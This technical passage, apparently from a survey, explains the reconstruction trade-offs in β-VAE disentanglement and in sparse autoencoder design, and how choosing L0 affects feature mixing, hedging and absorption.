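where J is the matrix of the decoder's columns and I is the identity matrix. S is diagonal exactly when the columns are perpendicular, and two latents then have equal noise variances when their columns have equal lengths. The symmetry therefore survives between factors that change the output equally strongly. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites come close to this case, since a small shift in either direction changes about as many pixels. Higgins and colleagues' model separated them anyway, which this simple version of the argument does not explain.

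Kumar and Poole tested the link between noise and columns on MNIST by letting the encoder correlate its noise only within groups of two or three latents. In many cases, JᵀJ developed a similar block pattern, in which columns from different groups were nearly perpendicular but columns in the same group did not have to be. In a second experiment, they generated data from two known latents and measured the angle between the known and learned latents. With a diagonal encoder, the runs with better losses reached the same solution, except for the order and signs of the latents.

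A unique solution can still be wrong, because a diagonal encoder finds the true factors only where they change the output in perpendicular directions. In the three-output example, the columns for x and y meet at about 109 degrees. Rotating the code by about 5 degrees makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the error from 0.245 to 0.232. If x and y are the true factors, the code with the lowest loss therefore mixes them slightly. If their columns had equal lengths and were not perpendicular, the best code would be rotated by 45 degrees and would mix them completely.

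Kumar and Poole's uniqueness result also applies only to solutions that reach the best possible loss. Training may stop at a worse solution, and they suggest this as one reason Locatello and colleagues got such different scores from different random seeds.

Later work supports the view that the diagonal restriction matters. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that disentanglement rose with β in models with diagonal encoders but showed no such trend in models with full covariances. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) removes the restriction with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can give the encoder's noise a more complex shape. It concludes that disentanglement depends on independence and perpendicular columns, and that other kinds of model can achieve it if training rewards these properties directly. A paper that reports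 the KL term as evidence should therefore state what form of encoder it used.

### The KL sparsity penalty

Some older sparse autoencoders also have a "KL" term in their loss, but it measures something else. Their latents lie between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses a target ρ for the average value of each latent, such as 0.05. With ρ̂ⱼ as the actual average of latent j over the data set, the penalty is

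Σⱼ [ ρ log( ρ / ρ̂ⱼ ) + (1 − ρ) log( (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ̂ⱼ) ) ]

Each term in the sum is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability ρ of heads and the other with probability ρ̂ⱼ, the average activation of latent j. If the latent's activations are close to 0 or 1, this average is roughly its firing rate. With a target ρ of 0.05, a latent that averages 0.05 adds nothing to the sum, one that averages 0.2 adds 0.09, and one that averages 0.5 adds 0.49.

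This penalty does not measure how much information a latent carries. If the target is 0.05, a latent that equals 0.05 on every input has no penalty, although it is never zero and carries no information. The penalty does not measure independence either, because two identical latents can both meet the target. Unlike the variational KL term, it discourages unused latents, because it grows without limit as a latent's average approaches zero.

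## The trade-off between reconstruction and the KL term

In a variational autoencoder, β sets the trade-off between reconstruction quality and a smaller KL term. In early experiments, a higher β often gave better disentanglement but blurrier reconstructions, so researchers looked for ways to improve disentanglement without blurring the reconstructions.

### Rate and distortion

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) treats training as a data compression problem. It calls the KL term the rate, R, and the reconstruction error, measured as a negative log-likelihood, the distortion, D. The β-VAE loss is then D + βR. Plotting the lowest distortion that an architecture can reach at each rate gives a downward-sloping curve, and the model with the lowest loss sits where the slope is −β. At that point, one more nat of KL would lower D by β nats and raise βR by the same amount,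 leaving the loss unchanged. Lowering β moves the model along the curve towards a higher rate and lower distortion.

The rate and distortion also limit how much information the code can contain:

H − D ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R

where H is the entropy of the data. It follows that D + R is at least H. With β = 1, a sufficiently flexible model can reach this minimum in many ways. For discrete data, it can copy every input perfectly through the code, with D = 0 and R = H. It can also leave the code empty and let the decoder learn the whole distribution of the data, with D = H and R = 0. Every point on the line between these extremes has the same loss.

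Suppose, for example, that the data is a single Gaussian number with variance 4. A decoder that ignores the code and always outputs the mean, with a noise variance of 4, has a rate of 0 and a distortion of 2.11. A decoder with a noise variance of 1 and one active latent has a rate of 0.69 and a distortion of 1.42. The total loss is 2.11 in both cases, although the squared error falls from 4 to 1.

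Alemi and colleagues found the same behaviour in real models. They trained 12 architectures on black-and-white MNIST digits with values of β from 0.1 to 10, for a total of 209 runs. One architecture had a decoder that draws each pixel with knowledge of the pixels it has already drawn, so it can produce convincing digits without using the code. These are its results, in nats:

| β | KL term (R) | Reconstruction error (D) | R + D | What the reconstruction preserves |
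|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Almost every pixel |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and its stroke width |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing |

The models in the last two rows have almost the same total, but only one of them uses its code. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, 14 models had totals within about 1 nat of each other, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. Alemi and colleagues therefore urge researchers to report the rate and distortion separately.

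As in Hoffman and Johnson's measurements, part of a high rate can come from codes that fit the prior badly. In the top row, that part is at least 75 of the 156 nats, because the codes can't hold more information about the digits than the digits' entropy, which is at most 80.2 nats, the best total.

In another test, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a single on-off factor. Each observation contained 0.5 nats of information about the factor. Ordinary training with β = 1 matched the data distribution perfectly but gave a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they instead minimised D + |R − 0.5|, the rate was 0.4999 nats and the codes formed two clusters, one for each value of the factor. They knew the right target only because they had generated the data. The data had only one factor, so the test also could not show whether setting the rate helps a model separate factors.

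### A linear example

For a linear model with Gaussian data, we can calculate the whole curve. Take one latent that encodes a principal direction of the data with variance λ. The encoder multiplies the input by a and adds noise with variance σ², and the decoder multiplies the latent by w. With a decoder noise variance of s², the latent's part of the loss, multiplied by 2s², is

λ(1 − wa)² + w²σ² + βs² (a²λ + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

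The first two terms are the squared error, averaged over the encoder's noise, and the rest is the KL term. Setting the derivatives with respect to a, σ² and w to zero gives

a = w/λ, σ² = βs²/λ, w² = λ − βs²

This solution exists only if λ is above βs². Otherwise the latent switches off. Substituting the solution back in gives the following values:

- An active latent has a squared error of βs² and a KL term of ½ log(λ / βs²).
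- An inactive latent has a squared error of λ and a KL term of 0.

Only the product βs² matters. *β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about Gaussian decoders in general. When the noise variance is fixed, changing β is equivalent to training an ordinary variational autoencoder with a different noise variance. The paper concludes that experiments using squared error cannot show that the β-VAE is a better kind of model.

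Suppose the data has variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 along its three principal directions, and s² = 0.5.

| | β = 1 (βs² = 0.5) | β = 4 (βs² = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| KL term | ½ log 8 + ½ log 2 = 1.39 | ½ log 2 = 0.35 |
| Squared error | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 2 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25 |

Decoding the means instead of random draws would give squared errors of 0.56 and 2.25, so papers should state which they use.

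Raising β switched off the second latent and made the first noisier, but did not change the direction the first encodes. In this model, β affects how much information the code keeps but not how well the remaining latents align with the factors.

If the variances are instead 4, 4 and 0.25, with βs² = 0.5, two latents are active, the KL term is 2.08 and the squared error is 1.25. Both active latents have σ² = 0.125, so their noise is the same in every direction and even a diagonal encoder can rotate them freely. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent mixes the two directions equally, but the number of active latents, the KL term and the squared error stay the same.

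With the original variances of 4 and 1, rotating the encoder and decoder by 45 degrees and letting only the noise readjust raises the squared error from 1.25 to 1.36 and the KL term from 1.39 to 1.50. Rolínek and colleagues describe this preference for principal directions.

### Training with a higher β

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the work, already describes a trade-off, which it attributes to a tight limit on the KL term removing fine detail from the reconstructions. A well-disentangled model may therefore have a worse likelihood than an ordinary one, which makes likelihood a poor measure of disentanglement.

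Higgins and colleagues could not calculate the best β, because it depends on the data and the architecture. They suggested choosing it with a disentanglement score, which requires some labels, or by changing one latent at a time and looking at the decoded images. They used β = 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for computer-drawn faces and 250 for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

Their scores on dSprites strongly favoured a higher β, but Fil and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. The table compares the two sets of β-VAE scores for the four factors other than shape. Fil and colleagues trained four models per setting with the original type of network. The ranges are standard deviations.

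| Method | Original score | Mean in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.6% | 82.4 ± 5.8% |
| VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% | 89.1 ± 15.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% | 89.0 ± 3.9% |

The original scores leave out the worst half of the training runs, which probably explains part of the difference. In the reproduction, β = 4 was no better on average than principal component analysis. Convolutional networks often scored close to 100%, but the decoded images showed that usually only two of the five factors had a good latent. This is another reason to distrust the β-VAE score.

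A higher β does not always improve disentanglement. On MPI3DToy, a set of rendered images of a robot arm with seven factors, Fil and colleagues got the best scores with β = 0.1. The evidence is limited because they trained three models per setting and the scores averaged only about a third across the values of β.

They suggest that a model has to reconstruct reasonably well before it can disentangle, so reconstruction and disentanglement may improve together over some range of β before the trade-off begins. This seems plausible, since a factor that is missing from the code cannot have its own latent. A lower β did not always improve image quality, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance. This distance compares the features that a trained image classifier extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, it was 198 at β = 0.1,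 171 at 1, 221 at 4 and 267 at 10.

### Large differences between runs

Peychev, Veličković and Liò (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Enforcing Disentanglement on Variational Autoencoders*, tested β more finely, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.2. They generated 267,021 images of squares, ellipses and triangles with known positions, sizes and rotations. They compared fully connected and convolutional networks, each with clean inputs and with inputs that had up to 20% of their pixels randomly flipped. They trained five models for each combination of β, network and input type, 520 in total.

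Their score came from the 2016 β-VAE paper. To compute it, they changed one factor at a time and trained a linear classifier to identify that factor from the change in the code. The score tended to rise with β, most steadily for convolutional networks with noisy inputs, but it varied widely between models with the same β. A researcher who trained only one model per value of β could easily pick the wrong β.

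At β = 4, some models encoded position in a rotated or curved coordinate system whose axes were still perpendicular. This resembles the linear example with two equal variances, because horizontal and vertical position affect the pixels about equally.

Disentanglement means storing the factors in separate latents. Peychev and colleagues argue that neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term is a useful measure of it, because neither captures this kind of independence. Their reason is slightly too strong for the KL term, which includes the total correlation, but their conclusion holds because independent latents can still mix the factors.

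They also trained classifiers on the codes of MNIST digits, using values of β from 0 to 4. Accuracy jumped between β = 0 and β = 0.1, which they attribute to less overfitting, and then tended to fall as β rose further. Weighting the KL term more heavily can therefore make a code less useful, even though the loss is meant to encourage disentanglement.

### Raising the allowed KL gradually

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, tried to avoid the trade-off by starting with a nearly empty code and slowly letting in more information. Their loss is

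reconstruction error + γ |KL − C|

where C is the target for the KL term. With γ = 1,000, the KL term stays close to C throughout training. For dSprites, they raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and for CelebA they raised it to 50. The idea is that the model first encodes the factor that reduces the error most, and gives each later factor a new latent without disturbing the earlier ones.

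To see which factors the model would encode first, they gave a decoder the true dSprites factors, each with a learned amount of noise, and raised C from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, with equal information about each. It began to encode size at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8. The experiment shows which factors the reconstruction error favours, but it doesn't test whether a model would separate them, because each factor already had its own input.

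The factors of a dSprites image contain only 13.5 nats (log 737,280), so at least 11.5 of the final 25 nats are not information about the image.

They then trained a full autoencoder on a coloured version of dSprites. Separate latents controlled vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three more controlled colour, and two stayed unused. The reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals by eye. This looks like a clear improvement over a fixed β, but the only evidence is example images, with no disentanglement scores or comparison of repeated runs. The final KL term is also weak evidence about such a model, because the researcher chose its value in advance.

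Later papers criticise the method. *ControlVAE* (2020) argues that a large weight on the KL target makes training focus on hitting that target, which leads to high reconstruction error. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that a hand-designed schedule is hard to control and may harm disentanglement on some data sets.

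### Penalising only the total correlation

The KL term includes the mutual information between the input and the code, so a β above 1 directly penalises information that the decoder needs. Kim and Mnih identify this as the source of the trade-off. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty on total correlation alone:

loss = reconstruction error + KL term + γ · total correlation

The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has the same loss, with γ = β − 1, but estimates the total correlation differently. Kim and Mnih estimate it with their second network, which they train to distinguish a batch of codes from one in which they have shuffled each latent separately to remove any dependence between latents.

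In the linear example, this approach avoids any loss of reconstruction quality. The best model with β = 1 already has independent latents, so its total correlation is zero and the extra penalty has no effect, however large γ is. The squared error stays at 1.25, whereas raising the weight on the whole KL term to 4 increases it to 3.25. But the penalty does not help to separate the factors either, and the latents can still rotate freely when two variances are equal. Any improvement in disentanglement must therefore come from nonlinear or non-Gaussian features of real data, or from how training proceeds.

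Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE on dSprites, using ten random starts per setting. At a reconstruction error of about 45, the best average score on the FactorVAE metric was 0.82 for FactorVAE (γ = 40) and 0.73 for the β-VAE (β = 4). Neither method separated shape and orientation well. Comparing models at equal reconstruction error matters because a code that matches the prior for every input has a total correlation of zero but contains no information about the input.

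On Shapes3D, the two methods had similar best average scores, and FactorVAE had a reconstruction error of 3,515, compared with 3,570 for the other. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is hard to tell how much it matters because Kim and Mnih used the Bernoulli error, which is well above zero even for a perfect copy of a coloured image. The difference could therefore be a larger share of the error that a model can avoid.

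Chen and colleagues plotted the MIG against the unweighted total, D + R, for a range of β on dSprites and computer-drawn faces. The β-TCVAE gave a better trade-off than the β-VAE, especially at high β, where the β-VAE's penalty on mutual information became too strong. This comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reconstruction, because models with the same total can have very different reconstruction errors. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on mutual information, but this made no significant difference.

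The advantage of penalising total correlation also depends on the network. FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites when Chen and colleagues used fully connected layers, whereas Kim and Mnih had used convolutional ones. The β-TCVAE generally had the highest median MIG, but about half of its runs could still score poorly. Locatello and colleagues later compared all these methods on a much larger scale.

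### Choosing a point on the curve

*Multi-Rate VAE* (2022) aims to produce the full rate–distortion curve from a single training run, so researchers would not have to train a new model for every β. They would still have to choose a point on the curve, and the curve does not show which model has the most disentangled latents. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement* describes finding the best β as practically intractable. It instead uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to increase the information in the code automatically. This removes the need for a hand-designed schedule, but checking whether the latents match the factors still requires labels or human judgement.

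## The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have a similar trade-off, with L0, the number of active latents per input, in place of the KL term. Raising L0 lowers the reconstruction error. Researchers usually compare designs by their sparsity–reconstruction curves, which plot the error against L0. Recent work suggests that when L0 is too low, the autoencoder with the lowest error mixes features, though most researchers have treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference.

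### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve, a researcher trains several autoencoders of the same design on the same activations, each with a different L0, and plots their errors. The autoencoders need the same number of latents because having more latents makes a low error easier to reach. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* divides the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so its values are one minus the fraction of variance explained. It also fits a formula for the error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4. With 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 at k = 32 and 0.34 at k = 128.

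Researchers usually call one design better than another if it has a lower error at every L0. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the usual reasoning in *Jumping Ahead*: latents must reproduce the activations faithfully to be useful and be sparse to be interpretable, and these aims conflict. When researchers use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, they have only the error left to compare at a given L0. Bussmann and colleagues judged BatchTopK this way and did not directly test whether people could interpret its latents. More recently, *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better curves of error against L0 than standard training on two language models, at three dictionary sizes and four sparsity levels.

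*ClasSAE* (2026) compares one point from each of several curves:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 346 | 0.899 | 67% |
| Matryoshka | 381 | 0.968 | 38% |
| TopK | 380 | 0.970 | 46% |
| BatchTopK | 381 | 0.973 | 71% |
| JumpReLU | 383 | 0.986 | 58% |
| Top-AFA | 1,184 | 0.991 | 66% |

Top-AFA explains the most variance, but it sets L0 automatically and uses about three times as many latents per input, so *ClasSAE* leaves it out of the ranking. JumpReLU ranks first among the rest.

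Two autoencoders with the same sparsity and reconstruction error can preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example in which both codes have an L0 of 1 and the same squared error, but each preserves a coordinate that the other distorts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that accurately reconstructing a single dominant component can hide large errors in everything else. For example, if one direction holds 90% of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly and loses half of the remaining variance still explains 95% of the total.

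### How each design sets L0

With an L1 penalty, the researcher chooses λ and learns the L0 only after training. The penalty also shrinks the latent values, which worsens the trade-off curve even when the latents have the right directions. Values that are all 10% too small add an error of about 1% of the squared length of the input. Some of the improvement in later designs could therefore come from correcting the values rather than finding better directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test of this for the Gated autoencoder, which applies the penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides which latents fire. Removing shrinkage explained a small part of the gain, and most of the gain was associated with better learned directions.

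TopK and BatchTopK let the researcher set L0 directly through k. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that because BatchTopK selects latents across the batch, the latents active on one input depend on the other inputs in its batch. After training, a single threshold for all latents therefore replaces this selection.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0 directly, using an approximate gradient. The researcher still chooses the strength of the penalty, so L0 is known only after training.

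Some newer designs try to choose the number of active latents automatically. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many to use for each input, and reports that the number rises with the complexity of the text or image. Top-AFA assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular, and uses this to estimate how many latents are needed to account for the length of the input vector.

### What happens when L0 is too low

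In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder trained below it cannot separate the features. They tested this on artificial activations with known features. Each feature is a direction perpendicular to the others, and each activation is the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The true L0 is the average number of features present per activation.

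Their smaller model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature but none of one another.

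Reversing the sign of the correlation gave the four latents a negative component instead. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero. It also grew as L0 fell below 2, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry most about negative correlations, because most concepts in language are unrelated. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a meaningless negative "Harry Potter" component.

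Their larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The commonest feature is present in about a third of inputs and the rarest in about 5%. They trained autoencoders at three values of L0:

- At 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly.
- At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were affected most.
- At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

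They then built an autoencoder with the correct dictionary, using the true features as its encoder and decoder directions, and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 new samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with the same L0 and mixed latents. The trained models also had lower errors at the other values of L0 below 11, including an L0 of 1, where their latents bore little resemblance to the features. A researcher who relied on the sparsity–reconstruction curve would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

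The comparison is slightly artificial, because nobody who knew the correct dictionary would limit it to five active latents when the average input contains 11 features. But researchers compare designs this way when they don't know the true L0, so I think the criticism of the curve is fair.

The direction in which L0 changed during training also mattered. Autoencoders whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end. Starting with L0 too high therefore seems safer than starting with it too low.

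### Why mixing features lowers the error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the result using an example with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1. Feature 1 appears alone in 40% of inputs, both features appear in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per input.

If latent 1 points exactly along feature 1, it reproduces feature 1 perfectly when that feature is alone. When both features are present, it misses feature 2 completely, which gives an error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

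Suppose latent 1 points partly along feature 2, with the two features in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. Its error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone, because the reconstruction wrongly includes some of feature 2, but only 0.077 when both features are present. The average error is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, less than half that of the correct latent.

The example keeps latent 2 fixed along feature 2. If latent 2 can also move, the error can fall to zero, with latent 1 representing feature 1 alone and latent 2 representing the sum of the two features. This solution is perfect by both measures on the curve, with one active latent and no error, but neither latent fires every time feature 1 appears.

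They prove two general results, both for autoencoders without biases whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. In the first, which covers two features and one active latent, the autoencoder with the lowest expected error mixes the features if they sometimes occur together. The second covers any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder can have active latents, a small amount of mixing always lowers the expected error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the expected error, which explains why training moved away from it in the five-feature experiment.

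The second theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It requires only that features occur together, not that they are correlated, and the gradient in its proof always favours adding a positive amount of the missing feature. In the experiments, however, there was no mixing when features were uncorrelated, and the mixing was negative when they were negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the direction reverses for negatively correlated features, but the gradient in their proof depends on the product of two positive strengths, so its sign can't change. The mismatch probably arises because the trained autoencoders have a bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The latents would then only need to represent departures from that average, which depend on the correlation.

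The theorem also implies that a TopK autoencoder with k equal to the true L0 should still mix features if the number of features varies between inputs, because some inputs then contain more than the average of k. BatchTopK can avoid this by giving those inputs more latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but expect it to behave like BatchTopK. Any mixing may be mild in practice, since the TopK autoencoder in Korznikov and colleagues' test with equally common features found nearly all of them at the correct L0. However, their cosine threshold of 0.8 would not detect a small amount of mixing.

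### Using decoder directions to choose L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require known features. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The proposed measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average over pairs i < j of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

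where wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. A correct dictionary of perpendicular features has a c_dec of 0. If two latents each have a component of 0.3 along the same extra feature, their similarity rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Their third theorem proves that this kind of mixing always raises c_dec.

In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the 50 features shared only 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped. JumpReLU autoencoders showed a similar pattern, and their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. When the autoencoder had only 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. The best L0 therefore depends on dictionary size.

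They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens each. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0. In both cases, c_dec began to rise sharply as L0 fell just below about 200. The autoencoders also did best at sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, at an L0 of about 200. On layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

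Most of the publicly available autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100. Jin and colleagues' main comparison, on layer 12 of Gemma, used L0 values from 60 to 120. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, that whole comparison falls in the range where a lower error may come from more mixing of features.

I would use c_dec only to rule out a bad L0, because it cannot detect every kind of mixing. For example, the directions (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 both mix two features, but they are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider c_dec more reliable for detecting an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best value, and they recommend combining it with sparse probing where labels exist.

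There may also be no single best L0 for a whole autoencoder. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. This could explain why JumpReLU, which has a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high.

### Hedging, splitting and absorption

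Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing at low L0 as a form of feature hedging, in which an autoencoder puts parts of several correlated features into one latent because it lacks the resources to represent them separately. *Feature Hedging* (2025) had found the same behaviour in autoencoders with too few latents in total. Adding latents reduces this kind of hedging but can make two other problems worse.

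In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. Jin and colleagues give the example of a "mathematics" latent that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and others. An input about algebra still needs only one active latent, so the split doesn't increase L0, and a more specific direction may fit the input better. Jin and colleagues object that splitting hides the general concept and uses up latents that could represent something new. Whether it is a fault seems to depend on the purpose, since someone studying how a model does algebra might prefer the split version.

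Absorption is harder to defend, because it leaves a general latent with arbitrary exceptions. Suppose a general feature is present in 100 inputs and a specific one in four of those, always with strength 1. With separate latents, the four inputs need two active latents each, for 104 activations in total. If the specific latent represents the sum of both features, the general latent can stay off for those four inputs, which reduces the total to 100 without changing the reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder can use the latents it saves to reconstruct something else, which lowers its error at the same L0. This also happened in the perfect solution to the two-feature example.

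The L1 penalty is also lower with absorption, at 96 + 4√2 ≈ 101.7 compared with 104 for the separate latents. Jin and colleagues prove that absorption gives a lower penalty under both kinds of sparsity when the reconstruction is equally good. In practice, exact absorption requires the two features to appear in roughly fixed proportions, because the combined latent has only one direction.

For each pair of latents with similar decoder directions, their remedy, C²R, penalises the square root of each latent's squared activations summed over a whole batch. In the example, the penalty is √100 + √4 = 12 for the separate latents and √96 + √8 ≈ 12.6 for the absorbed version, so it now favours the separate latents. This reversal depends on the general feature being much stronger or more common than the specific one. Jin and colleagues found that their condition held for 88% of 4,555 absorbed pairs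 in a trained autoencoder.

Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption by training nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the input without the later latents. The small first group therefore has to represent general features. But *Feature Hedging* points out that this group is effectively a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges, adding parts of the specific features to the general latent. Absorption subtracts those parts, so adjusting the weights of the nested losses can balance the two effects. Doing so gave better results on several tests than either a standard Matryoshka or an ordinary autoencoder.

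Jin and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoders had the least feature splitting and absorption, but were the only ones to lose reconstruction quality, so a comparison based on reconstruction would rank them last. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) likewise found that the design that reconstructed artificial data best did not have the best latents. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), TopK explained more of the variance than the paper's own method (76% at an L0 of about 32), but its most similar latents were near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

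### Where a better curve goes with better latents

Reconstruction and latents can also improve together. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on MedCLIP, a model of chest X-rays and their reports. They measured the correlation between each latent and each medical label, such as an enlarged heart, and calculated the entropy of each latent's correlations, which is low when a latent correlates mainly with one label.

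Autoencoders with better reconstruction tended to have latents that correlated more strongly with their best-matching label. Entropy was generally lower in autoencoders that balanced sparsity and reconstruction better. But it rose again at very low L0, as we would expect if too few active latents cause mixing.

The evidence is fairly weak. Renzulli and colleagues plot these trends but do not quantify their strength. The autoencoder they selected explained 98% of the variance with about 0.2% of its latents active per image, but its average entropy was 2.25 bits, compared with 2.38 for the original MedCLIP neurons. These values correspond to an even spread over about 4.8 and 5.2 labels, so the typical latent was still far from specific. Medical findings also often occur together, so a latent that mixes two of them can correlate well with either label. Renzulli and colleagues conclude that the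 standard measures are useful but incomplete.

The evidence against the sparsity-reconstruction curve is also limited. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiments use perpendicular features, with fewer features than dimensions, so they don't involve superposition. In Korznikov and colleagues' harder test, which did involve superposition, BatchTopK failed even at the correct L0. TopK did better, which they attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, leaving less room for alternative solutions. A correct L0 may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, and the design that works best on a small artificial model may not work best on a language model.

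Sparse probing alone cannot determine the right L0 for language models either, because the best value differs between tests. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, single latents became better and then worse at predicting known concepts as the number of active latents (k) increased, while simple explanations based on word patterns generally worked best with a smaller k. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used latents to adjust estimates of causal effects for differences between texts, and found a similar conflict. With 128 latents and k from 8 to 64, a smaller k generally gave more accurate estimates, but a larger k gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect more often.

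## Models that combine a KL term with sparse codes

A few models have both a prior and a sparse code, so researchers can measure reconstruction error, the KL term and the number of active latents per input. The KL term in these models depends heavily on how many latents are active, so the three measures are not separate checks. None of them shows which factors the latents encode.

### Sparse priors

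The standard Gaussian prior treats every latent as varying on every input. In their experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes, Mathieu and colleagues replaced it with a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian for each latent:

p(zⱼ) = 0.2 · N(0, 1) + 0.8 · N(0, 0.05)

The second number in each bracket is the variance. A latent drawn from the narrow part is close to zero and counts as off. The model had 50 latents, so a code that matched the prior would have about ten on for a typical image.

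This mixture prior also lacks the rotational symmetry that makes separated and mixed codes equally probable under the Gaussian prior. Under the mixture, the code (3, 0) is about 19 times as probable as (2.12, 2.12), which is the same code rotated by 45 degrees.

The ordinary KL term does not guarantee that the codes of the whole data set follow the intended distribution. Mathieu and colleagues therefore added a penalty, with weight α, on the difference between each latent's distribution over the data set and its prior. Because the penalty applies to each latent separately, it could be low even if all the latents were on for some images and off for others. They expect the reconstruction term to prevent this, because codes near zero overlap too much to store information, so every image needs some latents well away from zero.

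L0 is no use for this model, because an off latent is near zero but not exactly zero. They used the Hoyer measure instead:

Hoyer(y) = (√M − ‖y‖₁ / ‖y‖₂) / (√M − 1)

Here ‖y‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The measure is 1 when a single latent is non-zero and 0 when all latents have the same size. With 50 latents, it is 0.64 when ten are equal and non-zero and the other 40 are zero.

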